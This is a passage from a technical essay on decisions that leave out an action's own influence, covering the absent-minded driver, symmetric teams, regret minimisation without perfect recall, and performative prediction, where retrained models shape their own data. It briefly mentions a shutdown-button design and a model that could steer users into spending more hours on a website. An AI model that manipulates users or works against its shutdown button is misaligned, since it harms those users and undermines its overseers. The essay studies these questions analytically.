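This is highest at p = 1/3, so switching from the plan seems to raise the driver's expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction has an expected payoff of 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is 1/3 less than the plan gives him.

This driver has factored his decision, and the ignored variable B is his position on the highway. His position depends on his plan, because the more often he leaves, the less often he reaches the second junction. He took the odds of being at each junction from the old plan but the payoffs from the new one. The 2/5 chance that he is at the second junction makes leaving more often look attractive, but under the new plan he would rarely get that far.

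He won't settle at 1/3 either. Under that plan, the chance of being at the first junction is 3/4, and the best reply to those odds is p = 1/2. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise is p = 4/9, which gives the first junction a probability of 9/13. The plan's expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, so the loss is 4/27. Piccione and Rubinstein call this plan time consistent. The equilibrium rule gives the same plan when B is the driver's position.

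The driver might instead let the odds of his position change with p. The chance of being at the first junction is then 1/(1 + p), and the average becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach the same figure, partly on the grounds that a driver who updates his beliefs any other way can be led into a series of bets that guarantees a loss. But a driver who continues with probability 0.53 gets only about 1.28 per trip. A comment under *The Absent-Minded Driver*, an online post about the puzzle, explains that this happens because the formula averages over visits to junctions, so it counts a trip past both junctions twice, although the trip pays only once. The formula gives the right price for a bet offered at every junction, but it isn't what the driver should maximise.

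### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a paper with the same title as the later post, deny that there is any paradox. In their treatment, the driver at a junction chooses only what to do there, and assumes that he follows his plan at the other one. Let q be the planned probability of continuing, so that the chance of being at the first junction is 1/(1 + q). The two actions are then worth:

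Leave: 4q/(1 + q)

Continue: (4 − 3q + q)/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)

Leaving and continuing look equally good when 4q = 4 − 2q, or q = 2/3. Continuing looks better if q is lower and leaving looks better if q is higher, so only the best plan, q = 2/3, is a best reply to itself. The driver has no reason to change it and loses no expected utility.

He now holds both his position and his choice at the other junction fixed, and does better than the driver who held only his position fixed. A small change to the plan affects what he does at both junctions. Its total effect on the payoff is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of changing his choice at one junction at a time, each weighted by how often he reaches that junction. His odds of being at each junction match these weights. If he also imagines changing his choice at both junctions at once, he counts part of the effect twice.

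Piccione and Rubinstein had described a similar approach and proved that the best plan always passes its test, but they doubt that this approach is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should assume that his present choice is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Defenders of cooperation raise the same question about the twin prisoner's dilemma. Another question, raised in the online post, is why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute his original plan and carry it out.

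Aumann and colleagues' approach also requires lotteries, because neither plan without one is a best reply to itself. If the driver plans always to continue, leaving seems better, with an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. If he plans always to leave, he must be at the first junction, and continuing seems better, with a payoff of 4 rather than 0, because he expects to leave at the next. Always continuing is still the best plan without a lottery.

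Even when he follows the best plan, the driver misjudges the trip's value. At a junction, he values both exiting and continuing at 8/5, but the trip is worth 4/3. Grove and Halpern noticed that before setting out he would have considered 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at any junction he would refuse it.

He can correct the estimate by giving each complete trip the probability it had at the start and dividing it equally between the junctions on that trip. The first junction then has a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/5. However, if he still holds the other junction fixed, continuing seems to be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he no longer wants to follow the best plan. The plan is stable again only if he assumes that any change applies at both junctions, which brings back the original formula, 4p − 3p². In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde,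 Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study causal decision theory with odds based on visits and evidential decision theory with odds based on trips.

### When the sub-agents settle on a bad plan

Holding the other junction fixed doesn't always protect the driver. Suppose leaving at the first junction pays 1, leaving at the second pays 0 and never leaving pays 10. A plan is now worth

(1 − p) + 10p²

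Always continuing is the best plan, with a value of 10. Suppose instead that the driver plans always to leave. When he reaches a junction, he knows it is the first. If he continued, he would come to the second junction, where he assumes he would leave and get 0. So he leaves at the first and gets 1, which is 9 less than the best plan. If never leaving had a value of K instead of 10, the loss would be K − 1, which grows without limit as K increases.

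Always continuing is also a best reply to itself, since it is worth 10 and leaving seems to be worth only 1/2. In general, if the driver continues with probability q at the other junction, leaving seems to be worth 1/(1 + q) and continuing 20q/(1 + q), so he prefers to continue when q is above 1/20. At q = 1/20 he is indifferent, so this is a third plan he has no reason to change. It is worth 0.975, less than any other plan he could have chosen.

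So the best plan always passes Aumann and colleagues' test, as they note in *The Forgetful Passenger*, but other plans can pass it too. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, when the agent uses odds based on visits, the plans that pass are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of the expected payoff. These conditions can also hold at a lower peak or at the bottom of a valley. In the original problem, 4p − 3p² is concave (its graph curves downwards everywhere), so it has only one peak and the driver cannot settle anywhere else, but the graph of 1 − p + 10p² curves upwards. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) studies how to verify that a game's payoffs are concave, and shows that this is computationally hard in general when players forget.

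An evidential driver who uses odds based on trips avoids the bad plan here. He assumes that whatever he does now he also does at the other junction, so he compares 1 with 10 and continues.

### Teams that follow one strategy

A driver with one plan for two junctions resembles a team whose members all use the same strategy. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones to learn what they like. If the copies' shared strategy is deterministic, all the users see the same content and the system learns little, so the copies should choose at random.

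In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about such teams, where every player gets the same payoff and certain players can be swapped without changing the payoffs. Suppose these interchangeable players use the same strategy, and no small change that they all make together would improve the payoff. Then no single player can improve it by switching alone, even to a very different strategy.

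In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both make the same trip. If each taxi goes to work with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p = 1/2. At that point, neither taxi can raise the expected payoff by changing its own probability, because the other is equally likely to make either trip.

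The proof relies on small changes. Suppose both taxis always take people home, for a payoff of 1. If one of them switched to the other trip, the payoff would rise to 2. Now let each taxi switch with a small probability e. The probability that exactly one switches is about 2e, and the probability that both switch is e², which is much smaller, so the shared change also raises the expected payoff. In general, if one player could raise the payoff by switching alone, a small shared change would raise it too, so the original strategy wasn't a local optimum. Emmons and colleagues note that Taylor used a similar argument in 2016 for a related result.

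The theorem does not guarantee a good result. When the driver's payoffs are 1, 0 and 10, always leaving is a local optimum, because the value 1 − p + 10p² falls as p rises from 0. An equilibrium also need not be a local optimum. If both groups are large and each needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis make the same trip and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but its expected payoff is only 1/2, and any change to the odds that both taxis share would increase it.

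A designer who has trained a shared strategy to a local optimum therefore has to change at least two agents to improve it. In the original taxi game, if one taxi starts to favour work, the other does better by always going home, and together they can reach 2. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate games, a shared local optimum is deterministic if and only if no small joint change can improve it, even when the players change in different ways.

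A strategy may not be the best possible even if no sub-agent can improve the result by changing its own action alone. Suppose a team of ten robots gets 1 if all of them do a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one does b and the rest do c, and 0 otherwise. If the robots aim for the higher payoff by each independently doing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they succeed only about 39% of the time. They would do better if they all did a.

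Emmons and colleagues also tested two learning methods on randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were wholly random, the best shared strategy they found used a lottery in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. Across all the games, a single run of a method found that best strategy as rarely as 24% of the time, but the best of ten runs with different starting points found it at least 87% of the time.

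### Parts with different jobs

Sub-agents can also fail to coordinate when each makes a different decision. Suppose an agent can stop for a payoff of 1, or go on and choose between 10 and 0. If the first sub-agent expects the second to choose 0, it stops. The second then never gets to act, so choosing 0 is as good a reply as choosing 10. Neither can improve the result alone, and the agent gets 1 instead of 10. An agent that remembers its moves can rule this out by requiring each choice to be best from that point on, even at points it doesn't expect to reach.

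That requirement isn't enough if the agent forgets its first move. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent that chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again. Suppose two lefts give a utility of 1, two rights give 10 and anything else gives 0. If the plan is left both times, the second sub-agent believes the first chose left, so it chooses left too. Both sub-agents act, both have correct beliefs and neither would change its choice, but the agent again gets 9 less than it could have.

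Economists who study teams call a set of decision rules person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Roy Radner showed in *Team Decision Problems* (1962) that, under some technical conditions, such rules are also best for the team as a whole if the payoff is a concave and smooth function of the members' actions. For example, let two members choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, with a payoff of

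(x + y)/4 − (x − y)²

If both members start at 0, each one's best reply is to go 1/8 higher than the other, so they take turns climbing until both reach 1, where the payoff is 1/2. If we replace (x − y)² with the distance |x − y|, the payoff is still concave but no longer smooth. A member who moves up alone by a small amount e then gains e/4 but loses e from the distance term, so both stay at 0.

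Choices between separate actions can't be adjusted in such small steps. Randomizing between the actions allows intermediate probabilities, but the expected payoff then need not be concave, as in the driver's problem with payoffs of 1, 0 and 10. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier constructed a harder case, the climbing game, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two agents choose at the same time, and both get the payoff shown.

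| | First agent does a0 | First agent does a1 | First agent does a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent does b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Second agent does b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Second agent does b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If each agent at first expects the other to choose at random, the first agent's expected payoffs from a0, a1 and a2 are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it chooses a2. The second agent's expected payoffs from b0, b1 and b2 are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it chooses b2, and they get 5. The second agent can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to b1, after which the first can raise it to 7 by switching to a1. Neither can then improve the payoff alone. The best pair, a0 and b0, gives 11, but if only one agent switched to its part of that pair, the payoff would fall from 7 to −30. If the first agent expects the second to choose either b0 or b1, it prefers a0 to a1 only when the probability of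 b0 is above 37/78, or about 47%.

### Regret at each decision

Counterfactual regret minimisation, a learning method used in poker programs, does solve the problem of stopping for 1. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). It applies to agents that decide at information sets, which are groups of positions that an agent can't tell apart when it acts. The two junctions form one information set. An agent has perfect recall if all the positions in each information set follow the same sequence of the agent's own earlier information sets and actions.

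The agent plays the game many times and adjusts its odds separately at each information set. To do this, it uses the counterfactual value of each action, which is what the action would pay if the agent had played to reach that information set. The calculation still includes the odds of chance events and other players' moves, but it ignores the odds of the agent's own earlier actions. The regret at an information set I is the average amount by which the best single action there would have beaten what the agent did, measured by counterfactual value. The total regret is the average amount by which the best fixed plan would have beaten the agent's actual play. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, with perfect recall,

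total regret ≤ Σ_I max(regret at I, 0)

Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, treating negative regrets as zero. After T rounds, the regret at each information set is at most Δ√n/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs and n is the largest number of actions at any information set. As T grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the total does too.

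If the agent stops for 1 and would have chosen 0 afterwards, its regret is 0 at the first step and 10 at the second. The second regret counts even though the agent never reaches that step. The sum, 10, is above the total regret of 9, as the theorem requires. An agent that starts by choosing at random learns after one round to continue and then choose 10, so it gets 10 in every later round.

Without perfect recall, the bound can fail. Suppose one agent plays both parts of the climbing game. It chooses a0, a1 or a2, forgets its choice, and then chooses b0, b1 or b2. The method ignores the agent's own probabilities of choosing each first move, so it weights the three first moves equally at the second step. The counterfactual values of b0, b1 and b2 are therefore always −19, −17 and 5. If the agent starts by choosing at random, it plays a2 followed by b2 in every round from the second onwards,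 for a payoff of 5. The regret at each information set goes to zero, but the total regret approaches 11 − 5 = 6. The agent's payoff is also lower than the 7 reached by the two separate learners.

With perfect recall, ignoring the odds of the agent's own earlier actions is harmless, because the same actions by the agent lead to every position in an information set, so those odds would affect all the positions equally. Lanctot and colleagues later identified some games without perfect recall in which the guarantee still holds.

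Better memory would not raise the highest payoff this agent could get. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that perfect recall doesn't raise the highest achievable payoff for a single player who faces no chance events and isn't absent-minded. The agent could decide at the start to do a0 and then b0, and follow that plan without remembering anything it did. The loss of 6 comes entirely from improving each part separately.

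Absent-mindedness can greatly lower a player's expected payoff. Suppose a player must choose left or right n times without knowing how many choices they have made, and only one sequence, with equal numbers of lefts and rights, gives a payoff of 1. If they could remember their choices, they would get 1, but without memory they can do no better than toss a fair coin each time. This succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand when n is 10.

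An agent could avoid all the bad plans by comparing complete plans, but this may take too long. With perfect recall, a computer can find a single player's best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even when the game has a single information set and at most three moves, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) extends the result to games in which a player can forget what happened but not how far the game has progressed. In these games, even finding a plan within some fixed distance of the best is NP-hard. With more than one forgetful player, the game may have no equilibrium.

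Some kinds of forgetting cause less trouble. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) defines A-loss recall, in which any two positions that a player cannot tell apart first diverged through that player's own choice. The forgetful agent in the climbing game has this kind of recall, and efficient methods can find its best plan. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows that reordering the player's actions turns some other single-player games into equivalent games with A-loss recall, so the same methods can solve them. Designers of poker programs sometimes make the programs forget on purpose, because treating similar situations as one makes the game small enough to solve.

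## Performative prediction: a model that changes its own data

Ordinary machine learning factors a decision whenever a model's predictions affect the people they are about. If a bank's model gives a borrower a high risk of default, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank later chooses a new model by how well it fits the repayment records, as if those records would have been the same whichever model it had been using. The bank may not notice that it has left out the model's influence on repayment, whereas the designers of the paperclip machine deliberately left out the machine's influence on the button.

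Economists discussed the problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the answer Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose a forecast and its outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast. A graph of the outcome against the forecast must then meet the line where the two are equal, so at least one forecast will come true if published.

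This argument doesn't show that the outcome will be good. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however people respond to the predictions, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

### One model in two slots

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, a model is a list of numbers θ, and deploying it leads the population to produce data z from a distribution D(θ). A function ℓ(z; θ) gives the model a penalty on each piece of data, such as its squared error. This penalty, which machine-learning researchers call a loss, measures how badly a model does rather than how far it falls short of the best one. A model's risk is its average penalty.

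The decoupled risk has one slot for the model being scored and another for the model that shaped the data:

DPR(θ, θ') = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ')

Lower risk is better, so the two-slot value V(θ, θ') is −DPR(θ, θ'). The basic framework assumes that the population responds to a new model at once. In practice, people may take time to adjust, so an off-diagonal case (θ ≠ θ') can occur temporarily. Once they have adjusted, the real risk is DPR(θ, θ), which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) also describes as a diagonal.

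A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that the first model produces. This is the equilibrium rule's condition, applied to a single model instead of a lottery. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest real risk, so an unfactored agent would deploy it.

Retraining is the usual way to reach a stable model. The institution deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to that data and repeats. If the model stops changing, it is stable.

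### A lender's forecast

Suppose a lender forecasts defaults, measured relative to some normal level so that negative numbers are possible. A high forecast raises interest rates and therefore defaults, so that z = 1 + θ'/2. The penalty is

½(θ − z)² + 2z

The first term is for inaccuracy and the second is for the defaults themselves. Three possible forecasts give these decoupled risks.

| Forecast being scored | Defaults as if the forecast were 2 | Defaults as if the forecast were 0 | Defaults as if the forecast were −2 |
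|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −2 | 12 | 6.5 | 2 |

With the data held fixed, the best forecast is z itself, so retraining replaces each forecast θ with 1 + θ/2. The only forecast this leaves unchanged is θ = 2, which is exactly right and has a real risk of 4. To find the optimal forecast, we put θ in both slots:

real risk = ½(θ/2 − 1)² + 2 + θ

This is lowest at θ = −2, where it equals 2. The optimal forecast is too low by 2, but it reduces defaults from 2 to 0. The loss from factoring is therefore 4 − 2 = 2.

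A lender that starts with the optimal forecast, −2, and retrains will move away from it, to 0, then 1, then 1.5, and so on towards 2. Every step looks like an improvement. Moving from −2 to 0 seems to cut the risk from 2 to 0, but the real risk rises to 2.5. Moving from 0 to 1 then seems to cut it from 2.5 to 2, but it rises to 3.125. When the lender reaches 2, its forecast is accurate and its risk matches what it calculated, so it has no reason from the data to suspect a mistake.

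Now replace the weight 2 on defaults with any number c. Retraining still leads to θ = 2, because changing the forecast can't change cz when the data are fixed. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, make the general point that a term in the penalty that depends only on the data has no effect on which models are stable. The stable forecast has a risk of 2c, while the optimal forecast is 2 − 2c, with a risk of 2c − c²/2. The loss is

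2c − (2c − c²/2) = c²/2

It is zero if the lender cares only about accuracy, but it is 2 when c is 2 and 50 when c is 10, and it has no upper limit.

### Where retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. First, the penalty must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. Second, its slope in θ must change by at most β when the data move by one unit. Third, the data must move by at most ε when the model moves by one unit, with

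ε < γ/β

The earth mover's distance measures how far the data move. It is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the model that fits them best moves by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. In the lender's case, γ and β are 1 and ε is 1/2, so each round halves the distance.

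If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, retraining may not converge. For example, if z = 2θ' and the penalty is the squared error, each retraining doubles the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the penalty can change when the data move by one unit. But this bound may be too large to rule out any model. If the lender considers only forecasts from −2 to 2, L is 6 and the bound is 2 × 6 × 1/2 = 6, but no two of those forecasts are more than 4 apart.

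Miller and colleagues proved that a stable model can even be the worst model available. In their example, z = εθ' and the penalty is γθ²/2 − βθz. Take γ = β = 1 and ε = 3/4, which satisfies the condition for convergence. Retraining multiplies θ by 3/4 each time, so it leads to θ = 0. The real risk is

θ²/2 − 3θ²/4 = −θ²/4

This risk is highest at θ = 0. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model's risk is 0 and the lowest possible risk is −25, and widening the range can make the gap as large as we like. Moving θ away from 0 lowers the real risk because z moves with θ and the penalty contains their product. Retraining accounts for the change in θ but not the change in z, so it includes only half of the benefit.

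Their more general result has the same factor of two. Under one further assumption about how the data respond, the real risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining to converge. Small improvements in real risk then lead to the optimal model. But convexity doesn't make the stable model a good one, since the lender's real risk is convex for every c.

Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one, because an institution can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the institution needs to know what data every other model would produce. Miller and colleagues propose deploying random models, estimating how the data respond, and then minimising the estimated real risk. They tried this on a simulated bank whose applicants adjust their financial details to get loans. Even when the applicants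 responded very weakly, the method produced more accurate models than gradual retraining. The method assumes that the response takes a particular form, which was correct in this simulation, and it needed a few thousand samples. A method without such an assumption had not converged after a million. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that all earlier methods for finding optimal models relied on strong assumptions of this kind.

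### When no single model is stable

Much of the recent work concerns populations that respond abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

Suppose a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is 40% or less, and that similar students graduate 50% of the time with help and 10% without it. If the model predicts 10%, the students get help and half of them graduate, so retraining changes the prediction to 50%. The next group of similar students then gets no help and 10% graduate, so retraining returns the prediction to 10%. No single prediction is stable, so retraining keeps switching between the two.

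Some problems have a stable model that is hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard when ε is well above γ/β, even if the penalty is strongly convex and the data respond smoothly. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if its average real risk is no higher than the risk any single model would have had on the same data. They prove that the models that any no-regret learning method produces over T rounds form such a mixture, to within the method's average regret per round. They assume nothing about how people respond. One suitable method is to retrain on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch. In the school example, the prediction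 then settles close to 40%, sometimes just above the cutoff and sometimes just below. The students get help three quarters of the time, and 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% of them graduate.

Farina and Perdomo's test for stability uses a lottery's real value, while the equilibrium rule uses its fictional value. In the game against the opponent who copies a digit, tossing a fair coin satisfies the equilibrium rule but fails their test. The agent gets 0, but would have averaged 1/2 by always outputting 0 against the same sequence of digits. No other mixture of the two digits passes either. Their theorem doesn't apply to this game because it requires a method that keeps regret low even when the data respond to each choice after the agent has made it, and no such method exists for a bare choice between two digits. Such methods exist when the agent can choose from a continuous range and the penalty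 is convex.

A stable mixture also need not be a good one. In the lender's case, any lottery over forecasts that averages 2 is stable in this sense, and all of them have a real risk of at least 4. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows how to find stable mixtures while deploying only a few models, which matters if each deployment affects real people.

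### The case for leaving the influence out

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's real risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, the real risk of replacing it with θ is

DPR(θ, φ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, φ)]

The first part is the new model's risk on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in risk from moving the population, called steering. If the lender replaces its stable forecast of 2 with the optimal −2, the first part is 12 and the second is −10. The old forecast's risk on current data is only 4, so the new forecast's whole advantage comes from steering.

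Borrowers would probably welcome this steering, because it reduces defaults. But suppose z is the number of hours people spend on a website that earns 2 for each hour, so c is −2. The stable forecast is still 2, and people spend two hours on the site. The optimal forecast is 6, which gets them to spend four hours. Retraining loses 2 units of value in both cases, but here the loss protects users from a form of manipulation. A designer might accept it for the same reason that the designers of the path-specific agents accepted a lower reward.

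Steering can do harm even when a model is penalized only for inaccuracy. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, people's results match the model's predictions on average, and high results vary more than low ones. Every model is then stable, but the optimal model predicts zero for everyone, which makes everyone's result zero. If the results were exam marks, the most accurate model would make every student fail.

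The school example has a similar problem. Let the penalty be the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting graduation as 1 and dropping out as 0. If predictions must be whole percentages, the lowest real risk is about 0.19, at a prediction of 41%. This prediction is just high enough to deny the students help, so only 10% graduate. The model does well because students who will almost certainly drop out are easier to predict than students with an even chance. The stable mixture has a real risk of 0.24, a loss of about 0.05 compared with the lowest risk, but four times as many students graduate.

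How much an institution can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data. Under suitable conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. In one simple market model, two firms with interchangeable services are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. Real platforms may have far more power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a rough calculation, based partly on online experiments, in which Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a rival shopping-comparison site by changing that site's position in search results.

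However, the prediction still influences the outcome, as with the path-specific recommendation system. A forecast of 0 would leave the lender's defaults at 1. Retraining raises them to 2, which is as large a change as the optimal forecast makes by lowering them to 0. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may also settle on an unfair model. Designers who care about the outcomes can add a term for them to the penalty, as Miller and colleagues suggest for lenders who want fewer defaults. But such a term affects only the optimal model, because retraining ignores it. The school would need one to raise its graduation rate to 50%, since it would have to always predict 40% or less and accept that the prediction is too low.

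Another solution is to change what the model predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers models that forecast the outcome separately for each possible action. With a suitable measure of the forecasts' distance from the true probabilities, one round of retraining gives a model that is both stable and optimal. The school's model would predict that 50% of the students will graduate if they get help and 10% if they don't. Both figures stay true whatever the school does, but the model can learn them only from data on both students who got help and students who didn't. The school can then compare the two figures to decide whom to help, and influencing that decision doesn't make the model more accurate.

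## What decides the size of the loss

The retrained lender, the buyer of boxes and the forgetful driver lose different amounts for seemingly different reasons. Two features of the two-slot table explain most of the variation. One is how much V changes along a row, where only the copy's action changes. The other is whether the action with the highest real value is a best reply to itself.

The table below gives one or two versions of each case. W is 1,000 in the three-action game, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right, and the lender's values are risks with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

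| Case | What the second slot stands for | Fictional value | Real value | Unfactored agent's value | Loss | Is the best action a best reply to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game, equilibrium rule | The action B copies | 0.5 | −1,000 | −1 | 999 | No |
| Shutdown button, four actions | The action the person at the button responds to | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | No |
| Fixed odds for the button, each press costing 3 | A press with a set chance of one half | 6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.3 | Its score is undefined |
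| Newcomb's problem | The predicted action | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | No |
| Adversarial offer | The predicted purchase | At least 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Five-and-ten problem | Nothing real | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Does not apply |
| Driver paid 0, 4 or 1, position held fixed | The plan that determines his position | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 0.15 | No |
| Driver paid 1, 0 or 10, other junction held fixed | His choice at the other junction | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
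| Lender after retraining | The forecast that shaped the data | −4 | −4 | −2 | 2 | No |

Each case has its own units, so a loss of 9 in one row is not necessarily worse than a loss of 2 in another. The results below are new derivations from the definition of V unless a source is cited.

### When factoring costs nothing

Suppose the second slot never changes the ranking of the actions, so the same action is best in every column. An agent that follows the unconstrained, equilibrium or fixed-distribution rule then chooses that action whatever it assumes about the copy. If this action also has the highest value on the diagonal, an unfactored agent chooses it too, and the loss is zero.

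The condition about the diagonal is essential, because an agent can be right about every comparison within a column and still choose the worst action available. Idleness is better than studying in both columns of the student's problem, and taking both boxes is better than taking one in both columns of Newcomb's problem, but idleness and taking both boxes have the lower values on the diagonal.

The shared-odds rule can lose even when both conditions hold. In one such game, mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation gives each 0.9, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is best in both columns and on the diagonal. But the shared-odds agent cooperates with probability of about 0.48, because its calculation includes the chance that it defects while its copy cooperates. It computes a value of about 1.73 and loses about 0.05.

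### Two errors and their limits

Let δ be the most that V can change when only the second slot changes. In a table, δ is the largest difference between two values in the same row. If B responds to the action actually taken, the equilibrium and fixed-distribution rules lose at most 2δ, and the unconstrained and shared-odds rules lose at most δ.

To prove the first bound, let a* be the action with the highest real value, b the action the agent takes, and R' the distribution it uses for the second slot. Under the equilibrium rule, R' is the agent's own distribution. Write V(a, R') for the average of V(a, a') when a' comes from R'. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

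loss = V(a*, a*) − V(b, b)

= [V(a*, a*) − V(a*, R')] − [V(b, R') − V(a*, R')] + [V(b, R') − V(b, b)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the agent underrates the best action. The second is the advantage that b seems to have over the best action, and the third is the amount by which the agent overrates b. Both rules choose a best reply to R', so the second bracket is never negative. The first and third each compare values within one row, so neither can exceed δ. The loss is therefore at most 2δ. If the agent chooses by lottery, this bound holds for every action it might take, so it also holds for the average loss.

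An agent that follows the unconstrained or shared-odds rule could put a* in both slots with certainty, so its fictional value is at least V(a*, a*), the best real value. Replacing each V(a, a') with V(a, a) turns the fictional value into the real one and lowers it by at most δ. These rules can therefore overrate the chosen action by at most δ, so the agent loses at most δ.

In the three-action game, V(l, r) is W + 1 and V(l, l) is −W, so δ is 2W + 1. The bounds are 4W + 2 for the equilibrium and fixed-distribution rules and 2W + 1 for the other two. The actual loss is W − 1, less than half the smaller bound. For the equilibrium agent, the three brackets are −1, 1/2 and W + 1/2. Almost all the loss comes from overrating l and r. The agent also overrates c slightly, valuing it at 0 instead of −1.

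Newcomb's problem is the reverse. The brackets are 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0, so the agent assigns the correct value to taking two boxes but undervalues taking one box by a million dollars.

The same argument shows when a rule is safe. If a* beats every other action on the diagonal by more than 2δ, the agent can't underrate a* and overrate another action by enough to reverse their order, so the equilibrium and fixed-distribution rules must choose a*. A similar comparison covers the other two rules.

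### A game that reaches the bound

In the next game, a designer has set R' so that B always behaves as if the agent had waited.

| | Copy does x | Copy does y | Copy waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent does y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries in each row differ by at most 1, so δ is 1. Against a copy that waits, x and y both seem to be worth 1. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of y, it gets 0, while an unfactored agent does x and gets 2, so the loss is 2δ. Lowering every entry in the first row by 0.01 removes the tie and leaves a loss of 1.99.

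The loss under the equilibrium rule can approach 2δ but never reach it, because R' always gives some weight to the action the agent takes, and the agent doesn't overrate the part of R' that comes from that action. Suppose there are n decoy actions, each worth 0 against itself and 1 against anything else. The best action is worth 2 − 1/n against itself and 1 − 1/n against any decoy. If the agent picks a decoy at random, every action seems to be worth 1 − 1/n, so this random choice is a best reply to itself, but it actually yields 0. With δ equal to 1, the loss is 2 − 1/n, or 1.99 with a hundred decoys. The best action is also a best reply to itself, so an agent that used Armstrong's method of choosing between equilibria would avoid the loss.

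If an equilibrium agent settles on a single action with certainty, R' contains only that action, so the third bracket is zero and the loss is at most δ. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) uses the same steps to compare stable models with optimal ones. Its models minimise the worst average penalty over data distributions close to the observed one, but the argument doesn't depend on this precaution. It only requires comparing the optimal model's risk on the data that model produces with its risk on the data the stable model produces. For the lender, these risks are 2 and 12, so the loss can't exceed 10, and the actual loss is 2.

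### Influence multiplied by importance

V can change along a row only if the action affects the odds of B and B affects the utility. For a fixed action a,

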